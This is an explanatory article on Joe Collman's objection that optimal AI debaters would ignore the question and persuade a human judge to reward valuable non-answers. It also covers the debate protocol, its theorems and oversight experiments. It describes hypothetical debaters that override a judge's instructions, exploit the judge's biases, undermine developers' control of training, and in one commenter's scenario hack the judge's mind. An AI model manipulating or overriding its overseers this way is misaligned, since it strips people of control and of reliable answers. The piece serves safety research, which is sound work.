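# Joe Collman's objection that optimal play in AI debate won't answer the judge's question

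## What is AI safety via debate, and what is optimal play supposed to deliver?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of training AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for people to check. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer a question and argue over their answers in short turns. A human judge then picks one winner, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and their case for it rests largely on what the best possible debaters would do. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, Joe Collman objected that the best possible debaters would usually ignore the question, even if debate otherwise worked as intended.

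### Supervising what one cannot check

Much AI training depends on human judgment. In the easiest case, a person demonstrates the task and the system imitates them. When nobody can demonstrate the task, people can often still recognise a good attempt, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Training is harder when people cannot assess even the finished work. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, gives the example of an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such an agent might calculate statistics for hundreds of subpopulations and report only the most surprising one. A supervisor who approves the resulting paper rewards the agent for this selective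 reporting.

A second AI could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be wrong in a way the supervisor can't see. Someone should therefore look for flaws in the objection, then for flaws in that criticism, and so on. Debate structures this repeated criticism as a game.

### The game

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
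3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and gives a verdict for Alice or for Bob.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a "zero-sum" game), so each simply maximises its own probability of winning.

The debates take place during training. Once trained, a system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of the debates.

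"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt certain of Bali after the first two statements.

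If the judge can at least rank any two destinations, Alice can win only by opening with the best one, since Bob would answer anything else with a better one. The judge doesn't have to survey the world's resorts because the debaters do it.

The judge also doesn't hear every consideration. The points and counterpoints about beaches, February temperatures, the merits of Hawaii and so on form an enormous tree, and a debate follows only one path through it. If Alice had used her second turn to say "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and she would have abandoned her answer. That rule would be harsh in a conversation between people who are learning from each other, but Irving and colleagues defend it by saying they care about debaters at the end of training, who already use the best arguments available.

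### Self-play, equilibrium and the central claim

Such debaters would be trained by self-play, in which a system practises against a copy of itself. As one copy improves, the other has to improve to keep up. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way, and Go also shows how a weak judge can judge strong players. A novice can't evaluate AlphaZero's opening move, but can have a second copy of AlphaZero play out the game against it and then count the score.

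Optimal play, or equilibrium play, means a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, all such equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, known as the value of the game. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this fact to split a debate into two stages, choosing an answer and arguing for it. For any pair of opening answers, perfect debaters can work out how the argument would end. Choosing an answer then becomes a small game in which each debater picks the answer that will do best with this particular judge once both sides have argued as well as possible.

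Irving and colleagues expect the true answer to do best because they claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their example is a game in which the debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, can't concede this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits all his earlier ones, and Alice only has to find one inconsistency. Each debater may reveal a single pixel, and when the dispute has narrowed to one pixel, Alice reveals it and wins. When people at OpenAI played this game informally, the honest side usually won.

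If the claim is true, the hope is that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that self-play finds something close to such an equilibrium and stays there, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged weak points in debate, including a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to the first debater that starts lying again. OpenAI conceded that no theory guarantees that self-play reaches optimal play. The central claim is empirical, and results have been mixed. According to Li and colleagues, researchers found in 2020 that a debater can easily build a dishonest argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute, and much of the theory since then tries to prevent this. The evidence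 with human judges is fairly encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly saw no comparable gain.

### Theorem 1 and its judge

The mathematical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that reads a question and a debate and outputs yes or no. *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

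Without debaters, *H* can answer only the questions it can work out alone. Complexity theorists call this class P. Let one system supply a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, and the class becomes NP, problems whose solutions are quick to verify once somebody has found them (a completed sudoku, for instance). Now add an opponent. Alice plays *x* to get a yes, Bob plays *y* to get a no, and Alice can force a win exactly when

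∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement *x* such that, whatever *y* Bob replies, *H* says yes to the question *q*. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debaters reach PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them. Theorem 1 of the paper is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in the debate game solves it.

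Counting primes shows the mechanism. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must then say how many are 8 or less. She says four, which is true, but this commits her to three between 9 and 16, where there are only two. Bob points to that half. Alice must split it again, and at least one of her new counts must be false, because two true counts would add up to the true total. After four splits she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, and *H* checks it. For all numbers of up to a hundred binary digits, about 10³⁰ of them, a hundred splits are enough. *H* only has to add, subtract and test one number. Alice's best strategy is to give the right count at the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

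In Theorem 1, the problem comes first, and the designer then picks an *H* to suit it. The prime-counting *H* applies the same test to every transcript. If Bob used his turn to explain how to cure malaria instead of pointing to a half, *H* would just record that he hadn't pointed to one. If another procedure replaces *H*, optimal play solves whatever problem that procedure defines, which may not be the question the debaters started from. Theorem 1 doesn't establish which problem a particular person's way of judging defines. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

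The one machine-learning experiment in "AI safety via debate" also had a fixed judge, an image classifier trained in advance to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

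Later theorists have mostly kept this arrangement. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as a parameter of the game rather than a player. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory models human judgment as a black-box oracle, which takes a query and returns an answer. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, complain that previous work analyses the game "for a known judge" and largely ignores that debaters have to learn.

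Even an unbiased judge with no private agenda can make a wrong answer optimal. Kovařík and Carey imagine a question whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of switches are on, in a debate too short for either debater to reveal all the switches alone. The judge starts with no idea how any switch is set, and rewards the answer closest to the judge's own final belief. As long as one switch stays hidden, a sensible judge puts the chance of "odd" at one half. The only optimal answer is therefore "one half", although the true answer is always 0 (even) or 1 (odd).

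### What the 2018 paper asks of a human judge

A human judge needs instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues offer this sample: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." It doesn't mention the question. This hardly matters in the vacation example, since the most useful thing to tell someone choosing a destination is probably which one to choose. But the wording doesn't guarantee that the most useful true thing will always be an answer to the question.

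"AI safety via debate" also proposes that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, if it can show that its ignorance is justified. It suggests telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent has exposed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Suppose Alice is right that the judge should go to Alaska but defends her answer with a misleading claim about the weather, and Bob shows that the claim is misleading. The judge can give Bob the verdict and still go to Alaska. So even in the original proposal, the verdict can differ from what the judge believes, because it is also a training signal that changes how the debaters behave in later debates. Here it is meant to discourage misleading arguments.

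*AI safety via debate* (2018) worries mostly about judges' competence. People may believe what they want to believe, fail to follow a long technical argument, or be manipulated by a very capable system. The paper says that behaviour near equilibrium "depends critically on the human judge and the instructions", and it lists as a gap in its theory that it treats judges as limited but free of error. This gap is serious, because Lechner and colleagues prove that in some learning problems a few wrong verdicts can cause many times as many wrong answers. Even a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true things to tell the judge and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The 2018 paper mostly takes for granted that the judge is at least trying to do as instructed.

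"AI safety via debate" also treats each debate as a separate game. It argues that although debaters might remember earlier debates, this doesn't change optimal play in a repeated zero-sum game. That argument doesn't cover the judge, who isn't a player and might give a verdict with later debates in mind.

### Which instructions, and will the judge follow them?

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the Alignment Forum in July 2020, Abram Demski asked what instructions the judge should get and set three conditions. The judge's rule has to make truthfulness the equilibrium. It has to give a useful training signal before the debaters reach that equilibrium. And a human, with some coaching, has to be psychologically able to follow it, both while the debaters are still bad and after they have become good.

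The obvious rule is for the judge to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true after the debate. Demski thought this was a poor rule, and gave the example of adding up a long list of numbers before a judge who can add only two at a time. The debaters are supposed to learn to split the list and state the sum of each half, so that an opponent can attack the false half. Early in training, nobody has reason to believe such statements, so making them doesn't help a debater win. Catching the other side in a lie helps only a little, because it is weak evidence that one's own total is correct. Late in training, the debater that answers first can take the true answer, the judge comes to expect this, and the second debater's objections start to look like probable lies. The judge then has little reason to punish the first debater for a false statement.

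Demski also tried a rule that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. Under that rule, debaters do best by saying as little as possible. A debater can state that the sum is 92, decline to break it down, and wait for the opponent to make a claim the judge can check.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that the judge should assume that any statement the opponent leaves unchallenged could have survived a challenge in the time remaining. Under that rule, a debater that justifies its claims beats one that refuses to. Vanessa Kosoy preferred to keep the honest vote and supplement the weak training signal with other data, such as records of human debates. Demski wasn't fully satisfied but came to think the concerns could be addressed. Christiano doubted that imprecise instructions were holding debate back.

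Everyone in that discussion was looking for the right rule. The following year, Collman linked to the discussion and called the new post "essentially orthogonal" to it. Collman had also begun by asking which instructions to give, but then decided that the real question was how the judge will act. Collman's answer was "however the debaters are able to persuade the judge to act". Demski's third condition comes close to this, but it concerns whether a coached human can follow a rule, whereas Collman was asking about a judge who can follow the rule but has just heard a good reason not to from one of the debaters.

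## Why would the best debaters ignore the question?

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman imagines a debate over the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question and describes something people could do immediately to lower the risk of human extinction, resolve many coordination problems and move towards AI that acts on human values. He adds a convincing argument that ruling in his favour would be best for the world by the judge's own standards. Collman thinks the judge is likely to choose Bob, despite being instructed to select the response that best answers the question.

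### The argument

This judge is a consequentialist, who chooses the verdict by its expected effects on the world and not by the rules of the debate. Collman calls the reasoning the question-ignoring argument. It has six premises:

1. Whatever question the debaters have in front of them, a consequentialist judge is really deciding which verdict would be best for the world.
2. When enough is at stake, the judge acts on that decision even if the instructions point the other way.
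3. Between optimal debaters a great deal is always at stake, because the best information they could supply right now is enormously valuable.
4. That information usually has nothing to do with the question. There is no reason why the question somebody happened to ask should lead to the most valuable thing the debaters know.
5. A verdict is a training signal. By rewarding valuable information, the judge makes the debaters more likely to offer it in later debates.
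6. The debaters give whatever answer is most likely to win.

Therefore optimal debaters will usually give question-ignoring answers. The sixth premise is just the zero-sum game, and Collman takes it for granted.

Collman was more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play with human consequentialist judges, and expected some readers to find the point almost trivially obvious. Collman was only 70% confident that, in practice, the problem has no trivial fix and developers can't safely ignore it. Collman also doesn't claim that debate is unaligned in the limit, and says it would be "a good 'problem'" if unlimited training produced a system that always told people the best thing they could hear.

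The argument also assumes that debate works as intended in every other respect. One commenter doubted that optimal play against a human would look like advice and expected something closer to hacking, such as near-nonsense that puts the judge into a temporary trance. They would have been more surprised by an actual plan, such as one for a perpetual motion machine with a division by zero hidden in the proof, and even more surprised by a plan that worked. Collman agreed that debate can fail in many ways, but he was describing what happens when it succeeds. The judge may hear a balanced case, come to believe only true statements and still not choose "4", because a judge can believe that an answer is the better one without deciding that it should win.

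### A payoff table

Most of the premises concern the judge. A small table, which is an illustration and not part of Collman's post, shows how the judge's behaviour determines the debaters'. Suppose each debater can open with either its best direct answer or its best question-ignoring answer, and both then argue as well as possible. When the judge faces one answer of each kind, the question-ignoring one wins with probability *r*. When both answers are of the same kind, each debater wins half the time. (As Kovařík and Carey note, a designer can ensure this symmetry by treating the debaters equally and randomising who argues first.) Alice's chances of winning are then:

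| | Bob answers directly | Bob ignores the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers directly** | 1/2 | 1 − *r* |
| **Alice ignores the question** | *r* | 1/2 |

When *r* is greater than 1/2, Alice does better by ignoring the question whatever Bob does. If Bob answers it, ignoring it raises her chance of winning from 1/2 to *r*. If Bob ignores it, her chance rises from 1 − *r* to 1/2. With *r* = 0.6, those are increases from 50% to 60% and from 40% to 50%. Bob's position is the same, so at the only equilibrium both ignore the question. Each then wins half the time, as they would if both answered, but a debater who went back to answering while the other didn't would win less often.

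Optimal debaters switch abruptly when *r* crosses one half, from always answering directly at 0.49 to never doing so at 0.51. At 0.49, the judge would still reward a question-ignoring answer almost half the time if a debater offered one, so a long run of direct answers doesn't show that the judge is firmly committed to the rules.

*r* already takes account of everything Alice can say in favour of sticking to the question, so it isn't just the judge's first reaction to Bob. It varies between judges and questions, and the "usually" in Collman's title amounts to a claim that *r* exceeds one half for most questions.

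Theorem 1, the result that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, still holds despite the objection because its judge is an algorithm, which gains nothing from better advice in the next debate. The designer can choose an algorithm for which *r* is zero, but can't choose a human judge's values to suit each question.

With some instructions, Bob doesn't have to persuade the judge to break the rules. The 2018 sample instruction was to reward "the most useful true thing". If Bob's plan would work, what he says is true and much more useful than "4", so a judge who followed that instruction literally would choose him. Irving and colleagues presumably meant useful as an answer to the question.

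Later rules were narrower. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which the judge had to decide whether a claim plus an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. That ties the verdict to a particular claim, though "helpful" still leaves the judge some discretion. The instruction in Collman's example leaves none, so in that case Bob does have to persuade the judge to disobey it.

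### Why not answer and then add the rest?

Bob could have answered the question and still presented his plan by saying "4, and by the way", followed by the plan. Collman replies that if the rules cap an answer at *k* bits, the judge is in effect deciding which *k*-bit output is best to select. Every bit Bob uses on 2 + 2 could have held something more valuable. The question matters only because it lets Bob save space by writing "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4".

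Whether this squeezes out the direct answer depends on what the last bit is worth. Suppose a debater spends *x* bits on other information, worth *v*(*x*) to the judge, and the remaining *k* − *x* on the question, worth *d*(*k* − *x*). If both uses have diminishing returns, the best split is the one where one more bit would be worth the same in either use. The direct answer disappears entirely only if

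*v*′(*k*) > *d*′(0),

meaning that the last bit of other information is still worth more than the first bit of an answer.

"What is 2 + 2?" is an awkward example here because Bob can answer it in passing with a single character, which also lets the judge reward him without openly breaking the rules. A better example for Collman would be the request for a hundred-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, which Irving and colleagues use to illustrate long answers. If the limit is a hundred pages, a proper answer leaves no room for anything else. A direct answer to a hard question also gives the opponent more to attack, and Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the other side's arguments.

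Real caps can be very tight. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a claim together with its two to four supporting claims, and found it very difficult to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in so little space. Designers also have a safety reason to keep statements short, because a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate a judge. With a looser cap, the debaters eventually run out of things to say that are worth more than the answer, and then they give it, though perhaps only after many pages. Even with no cap, the judge's time would limit the debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to read a debate and decide within ten minutes.

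But a tight cap also restricts Bob. He can argue for his plan in later turns, but the plan itself has to fit into the opening answer. The commenter who expected hacking thought that debaters with very little space might instead give hints, such as "renormalize the vector, then differentiate", and that people might well follow the rules then. So the strict version of Collman's conclusion, that debaters leave out the answer entirely, seems most plausible when there is room for very valuable advice but not for both the advice and the answer. Collman guessed that optimal debaters would use no bits on a direct answer to most questions, but was much less sure about debaters who are merely very capable.

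A debater can also come to ignore the question gradually. Collman expected that as systems improve, their answers would drift from clarifying the question to adjusting it, then to generalising, extending and appending, and finally to ignoring it. In terms of the cap, *x* rises from 0 to *k*. A commenter objected that training changes the network's parameters, not the bits of its answer. Collman agreed, and had only wanted to check that answers could change this way without a sudden jump. If they do, a loose cap delays the last stage but doesn't stop most of the text from being about something else.

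### The judge has already heard Bob's plan

Two commenters asked why Bob should win if the judge hears both answers either way. The judge can act on Bob's plan and still declare Alice the winner. One of them said that, as judge, they would probably call "4" the correct answer while still being very interested in Bob's.

Collman agreed that the judge can use both answers. The reason to choose Bob is that the verdict will affect what debaters say in future. In Collman's analogy, the people who set the question, the judge and the debaters are in a building that is on fire, about to fall off a cliff and at high risk of an elephant stampede. They are unaware of most of this or aren't paying attention to it. The question is "What time should we have lunch?" This time Alice ignores the question. She says there is a fire, and persuades the judge that the fire and many other dangers are real. Bob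 says that one o'clock would be best.

The judge could escape the fire and still vote for Bob's answer of one o'clock. But whatever led Alice to mention the fire will probably also lead her to mention the next danger, so the judge has good reason to encourage it by voting for her. Or the judge may think it mad to keep talking about lunch. Collman thought that very few people, and possibly none, would vote for Bob here, and he wouldn't want the values of anyone who did to have a large impact.

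The judge's choice is easy in the analogy, because anyone can check whether a building is on fire. A plan to prevent human extinction is much harder to check, and the judge has to rely on Alice to find what is wrong with it. One verdict among thousands may also have little effect on the debaters, although in the 2018 design human verdicts train the model that judges most of the debates. Collman's more general reply puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects reliable answers. They have to be confident that there is usually no compelling argument for a non-answer, and doubts about this particular argument don't justify that confidence. This is a fair point, because an optimal debater would find such an argument if there were one. But an optimal opponent would also find the best reply, so the possibility of a good argument doesn't by itself raise *r* above one half.

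### Newcomb's problem, and the end of training

One of the two commenters compared the judge's position to the transparent Newcomb problem, a decision theory puzzle that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes. Someone sees two transparent boxes and may take one or both. A reliable predictor has put a thousand dollars in the first. It has put a million in the second only if it predicted that this person, on seeing both boxes full, would take the second alone. When both boxes are full, taking both seems to gain an extra thousand dollars, but people who would take both generally find the second one empty.

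In the commenter's version, voting for the useful non-answer is like taking one box. Voting for "4" and then using Bob's plan is like taking both, and debaters who expect a judge to do this won't offer the plan. If the case for Bob rested on this comparison, it would be easy to find judges it wouldn't sway. The commenter suggested choosing someone who doesn't see their choices as deciding what kind of agent to be.

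Collman answered that the judge needs no exotic decision theory. During training, the judge's verdict causally affects what the debaters do next, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem comes too late to affect what is in the boxes. So even a judge who would take both boxes can care about the verdict's effect on the debaters.

The commenter had assumed that the debaters had finished training, so the verdict could teach them nothing. This was a natural reading of "optimal play", but the reason for rewarding Bob depends on debaters who can still learn. That reason can apply to optimal play if the judge believes, or Bob can persuade the judge, that the debaters are still in training. If the judge knows that training is over, this particular reason no longer applies.

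The commenter then predicted that the debaters would keep ignoring questions out of habit. Collman expected them to stop, provided that they knew training had ended and that their only convincing arguments for ignoring questions were about the training signal. A general question-answerer has to handle new situations, so it should be able to work out the best debating tactics for this one. In the 2018 design, though, a trained system can answer without a debate, so there is no verdict to win and optimal play no longer determines what it should say. Its behaviour then depends on how its training generalises. Collman considered all this a side issue because he was mainly concerned with behaviour during training.

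### Perfect debaters and limited ones

"Optimal" can mean the best policy for a system with perfect knowledge and unlimited size and computing power, or the best policy for a system with fixed limits on all three. Collman thinks the argument is clearer for perfect systems, which always have something extraordinary to offer. A limited system may know nothing more valuable than the answer to the question.

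Collman nevertheless expects that, for some judges, the argument will apply to limited systems soon after they become useful for general questions. The turning point comes when a system is better than its users at deciding which question would be most useful to ask next. Until then, a person's choice of question is reasonable evidence that the answer is worth having, so the premise that the most valuable information lies elsewhere is weak. After that, the system will often have something better to offer, but its advantage over a direct answer must still be large enough to outweigh whatever harm the judge sees in breaking the rules. Collman admits that this is vague and depends heavily on the judge, and can imagine narrow systems for which the problem stays theoretical for a long time.

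A limited debater also has to discover what the judge will reward. Lechner and colleagues stress that a learner can't necessarily find a winning strategy just because one exists. In one of their examples, a debater keeps any answer that hasn't yet lost. With probability one quarter, it starts with a wrong answer that its opponent could beat, but the opponent never chooses a reply that exposes the error, so the debater never corrects it. Similarly, two debaters who always answer directly might never find out that the judge would prefer something else. The gradual slide makes this less likely, because a debater can start learning what the judge likes by adding one useful remark to its answer and winning slightly more often.

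### Later turns

At every turn, a debater can defend what it has already said, offer new information that the judge values for its own sake, or do some of each. Collman expects debaters to open with their most valuable information and spend some effort on justifying it. But each further argument for the same claim adds less, and eventually a new piece of information is worth more to the judge than extra confidence in the old one. The *k*-bit question then applies to the whole transcript. In the limit, the transcript fills up with hugely important claims, each justified only until something else became a better use of the space. The only workaround Collman mentions is to discard the transcript and somehow give the judge amnesia.

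The debater hands over the information before the verdict and asks for nothing in exchange, so this isn't quite bribery. Collman also considered real bribery, in which a debater offers valuable information in one branch of a debate in return for a win in another. That probably wouldn't work in the formats Collman had seen, because the two debaters usually have the same information to offer, and a judge who can override earlier rewards with larger later ones can't make a binding deal.

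Thin justification matters because debate depends on each side looking for the other's mistakes. Alice would still have good reason to point out that Bob's plan would kill people, since that is very valuable information. But she has reason to mention a smaller or less certain flaw only if she has nothing more valuable to say. Collman's example is a hypothesis that people could test with a cheap experiment that looks low-risk. The judge might reasonably want to hear about it even with little evidence that it is true. But if Alice has more to gain by offering her own hypothesis, neither debater has an incentive to check that the experiment really is low-risk.

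## Is the judge making a mistake, and would it matter in practice?

Suppose Bob persuades the judge to reward his plan over "4". If that is a mistake, developers could fix debate by finding a wiser judge. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman considers two reasons to think it is a mistake: Bob's information could wait, and rewarding it now damages training.

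### Asking for the information later

People can probably learn whatever the debaters know by asking the right question later. Following the rules delays this by a few hours, days or weeks, but people then get the information through a process they have thought about carefully. Hurrying seems perverse if it means training the system not to answer questions.

Collman replies that delay causes enormous losses. He roughly estimates, though he says he may be wrong, that the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars permanently out of reach every second. If humanity is alone, he conservatively puts the expected loss at 10²⁰ possible lives per second. The losses are greater still when he considers existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Each second the world wastes instead of reducing that risk might lose a thousand stars on a wildly optimistic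 view, and his own guess is ten million. He doesn't recommend reckless haste, but he thinks a capable debater could persuade a judge that speed matters, "since it's true".

On these figures, nearly all the loss comes from existential risk. A week's delay loses about 1.2 million stars to expansion, and Collman thinks the world loses that many in an eighth of a second by neglecting existential risk. So the judge should care far more about whether a verdict makes catastrophe less likely than about how quickly the information arrives. If following the rules leads to even a slightly safer system, that benefit could easily outweigh a week's delay.

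Collman anticipates this too. A debater could respond to a cautious judge by suggesting a safety improvement to the debate protocol, or a more careful approach to existential risk in general. It's hard to argue that "4" is worth more than either, so Bob would give different advice but still ignore the question.

But Collman's reply exaggerates the delay. The judge has already heard Bob's plan, so the verdict only affects how soon later information arrives. Anyone who wants that information can make the next question "What is the most valuable thing you could tell us?", and the information would then be a direct answer. A developer running thousands of debates might wait only minutes. The objection is stronger than the reply when somebody can and will ask that question. The reply works better for a judge who can't choose the questions, such as a contractor working through a fixed list, and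 who doubts that anyone else will ask.

### What rewarding non-answers does to training

Collman expects two kinds of harm. The first is that developers lose control over what the system learns. Normally they can steer training by choosing the questions, for example by asking about chemistry if the system is weak at it. Once the debaters ignore questions, a chemistry question produces the same output as any other. To get different training data, people would have to "adjust the world" so that something else became the most valuable thing to say. Each debate does change the world a little, because people now know what the debaters told them, so the debaters would usually move on to something new. But if the most valuable message is "You need to do X now", they might repeat it until somebody does X.

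The other harm is that dishonest debaters have more ways to deceive the judge. A developer might know of a narrow class of questions on which honest answers reliably win, or on which a dishonest answer would do little damage, and train only on those. This precaution is useless if the debaters can talk about anything. They can also search a much larger range of outputs for one that exploits the judge's biases. Collman finds it easy to imagine that most judges would prefer a radical solution that promises to save the world over a reminder that following the rules will work out for the best. He adds that this isn't certain, because developers pick the judges.

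A far-sighted judge could treat these harms as a reason to vote for "4". If the harms are severe, the judge should follow the rules to prevent them, and if they are mild, there isn't much of a problem.

Collman finds this plausible but not decisive. Rewarding non-answers may not stop the system from improving, even if it stops people from directing the improvement. A debater might also convince the judge that people gain more from a steady supply of valuable advice than from a system that answers their questions. Or a debater could argue that the judge only needs to reward direct answers to important questions, and that "What is 2 + 2?" isn't important.

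If a single verdict can't do training much harm, it can't do much good either, since Bob's case also depends on how the verdict affects training. The judge is comparing two effects of the same verdict, so how much one verdict influences training makes little difference to the comparison.

Collman thinks the concern about training supports a compromise better than it supports strict obedience. The judge could favour the direct answer with some probability *p*, depending on the context, and the non-answer otherwise. But optimal debaters wouldn't respond with a mixture. They would always answer when *p* is above one half and never answer when it is below. If *p* is 0.6, for example, both debaters always answer, so the judge never gets to make an exception. That could suit a judge who wants to keep control of training, because being slightly more likely than not to follow the rules would be enough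 to always get direct answers on the questions that matter for control.

Collman's intuition is that the training argument holds only when the non-answer isn't too much more valuable than a direct answer. Perfect debaters almost always have something vastly more valuable to say, so in their case his reply looks stronger than the training argument. With limited debaters, the training argument looks stronger, because their unprompted advice may be only moderately useful, while the developers start losing control of training straight away.

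### Can a rational judge produce a bad result?

A later commenter thought Collman's main claim quite likely but found the argument for it suspicious. Collman had written that a consequentialist judge would reward non-answers because of their effect on training, and that this is probably undesirable. The commenter replied that if it is bad, and people can know that it is, a rational judge would know it too and refuse. Non-answers would then win only if they deserved to or if optimal debaters tricked the judge, and in the second case the problem would be manipulation, not consequentialism.

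Collman replied that both happen, and that people will struggle to tell them apart. A non-answer would be a clear warning if aligned systems (roughly, those that pursue what people want) always answered the question. It is much weaker evidence if they sometimes have good reason not to, because illegitimate non-answers can then pass as legitimate.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 1% of systems are misaligned and ignore 90% of questions. A non-answer then raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 90% if aligned systems ignore one question in a thousand, but only to 1.8% if they ignore half.

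Collman also said he had never assumed a rational judge. He expects developers to choose people who are highly rational by ordinary standards, "but that's a low bar", and he thinks every person and every group has inconsistencies that optimal debaters would exploit. A judge can believe exceptions are bad in general, decide this case is different, and be wrong. Adding an overseer to check the judge's exceptions doesn't obviously help, because the debaters would then look for exceptions that persuade both of them.

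He also noted that people can't make binding commitments in advance, and that just saying the words doesn't count. This suggests a possibility that the dilemma leaves out, which is that a rational judge can contribute to a bad result without being manipulated. A government, for example, might prefer never to pay ransoms. If it could make itself unable to pay, kidnappers would have nothing to gain by taking hostages. But once they have taken one, paying may be the best option left, and kidnappers who foresee this will go ahead. Optimal debaters likewise choose their answers by predicting what the judge will do after hearing them. Before a debate, a judge might want to be someone who never makes exceptions, but after hearing Bob, the same judge might correctly conclude that an exception would do more good than harm. The judge would consider the damage this particular verdict does to training,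 but not the damage that comes from being predictable.

Collman has the stronger case in this exchange, though he had to adjust his position and admitted that he might be describing what he now thought, not what he had originally written. His argument that optimal debaters ignore the question works even if nobody manipulates the judge, but his argument that this is bad relies heavily on manipulation being possible or on the judge being unable to commit. Someone who expects a well-designed debate to prevent manipulation could accept that the debaters would ignore the question and worry much less about it. Collman also conceded that it is much less clear when these problems would appear in debates between imperfect players.

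### Attacks on the judge's mind

The commenter who expected optimal debaters to hack the judge had a more drastic objection. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs carefully adjusted to make a network behave absurdly, and human brains may have similar weaknesses. Optimal play might then resemble Core War, a game in which two programs share a computer's memory and try to disable each other. Whichever debater hacked the judge first would want to leave nothing for the other to exploit, much as a hacker expecting a rival might wipe the operating system and leave only a program that repeats one output. The judge might end up dead or "a twitching mess". Or, if a red button delivers the debater's reward, the judge might end up wanting only to have as many red buttons pressed as possible. The debaters could cause this just by trying to win, without any long-term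 plan.

Collman thought such outcomes much less likely if a judge reads only about 1,000 characters from each debater. His main reply was that his objection applies even when debate works as intended. The commenter may still be right about unlimited debaters, since optimal debaters will hack the judge if that wins more often than honest advice does. But they still won't answer the question, so the commenter's prediction isn't a defence of debate. If Collman is right, protecting the judge from manipulation wouldn't be enough to get the question answered.

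### How capable do the debaters need to become?

None of this would matter much if debate could do everything people need from it before the debaters start ignoring questions. Collman thought this unlikely in 2021 and wanted to see a strong argument for it. He wasn't comfortable assuming that well-chosen judges will follow instructions whatever the context and consequences. He had no estimate of when the problem would arise, but he expected it to become a practical issue eventually unless developers addressed it carefully, and probably even if they did.

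How far debate has to scale came up again under a 2024 post about an experiment with AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer while the judge asks it questions. When the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, judges did better with debate on every task. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but results on the other tasks were mixed. The debaters had to defend one of two given answers, and the researchers hadn't trained them to win, so the experiment couldn't show whether trained debaters would ignore a question.

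Kenton and colleagues published the post on 8 July 2024. In the comments, which also appear in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* on the forum LessWrong, Collman asked why such research should be expected to make anyone safer. He thought it would probably lead to a method that seems to work but fails catastrophically sooner than to one that works. He expected this whether the aim was a protocol that scales directly to superintelligence or something more modest.

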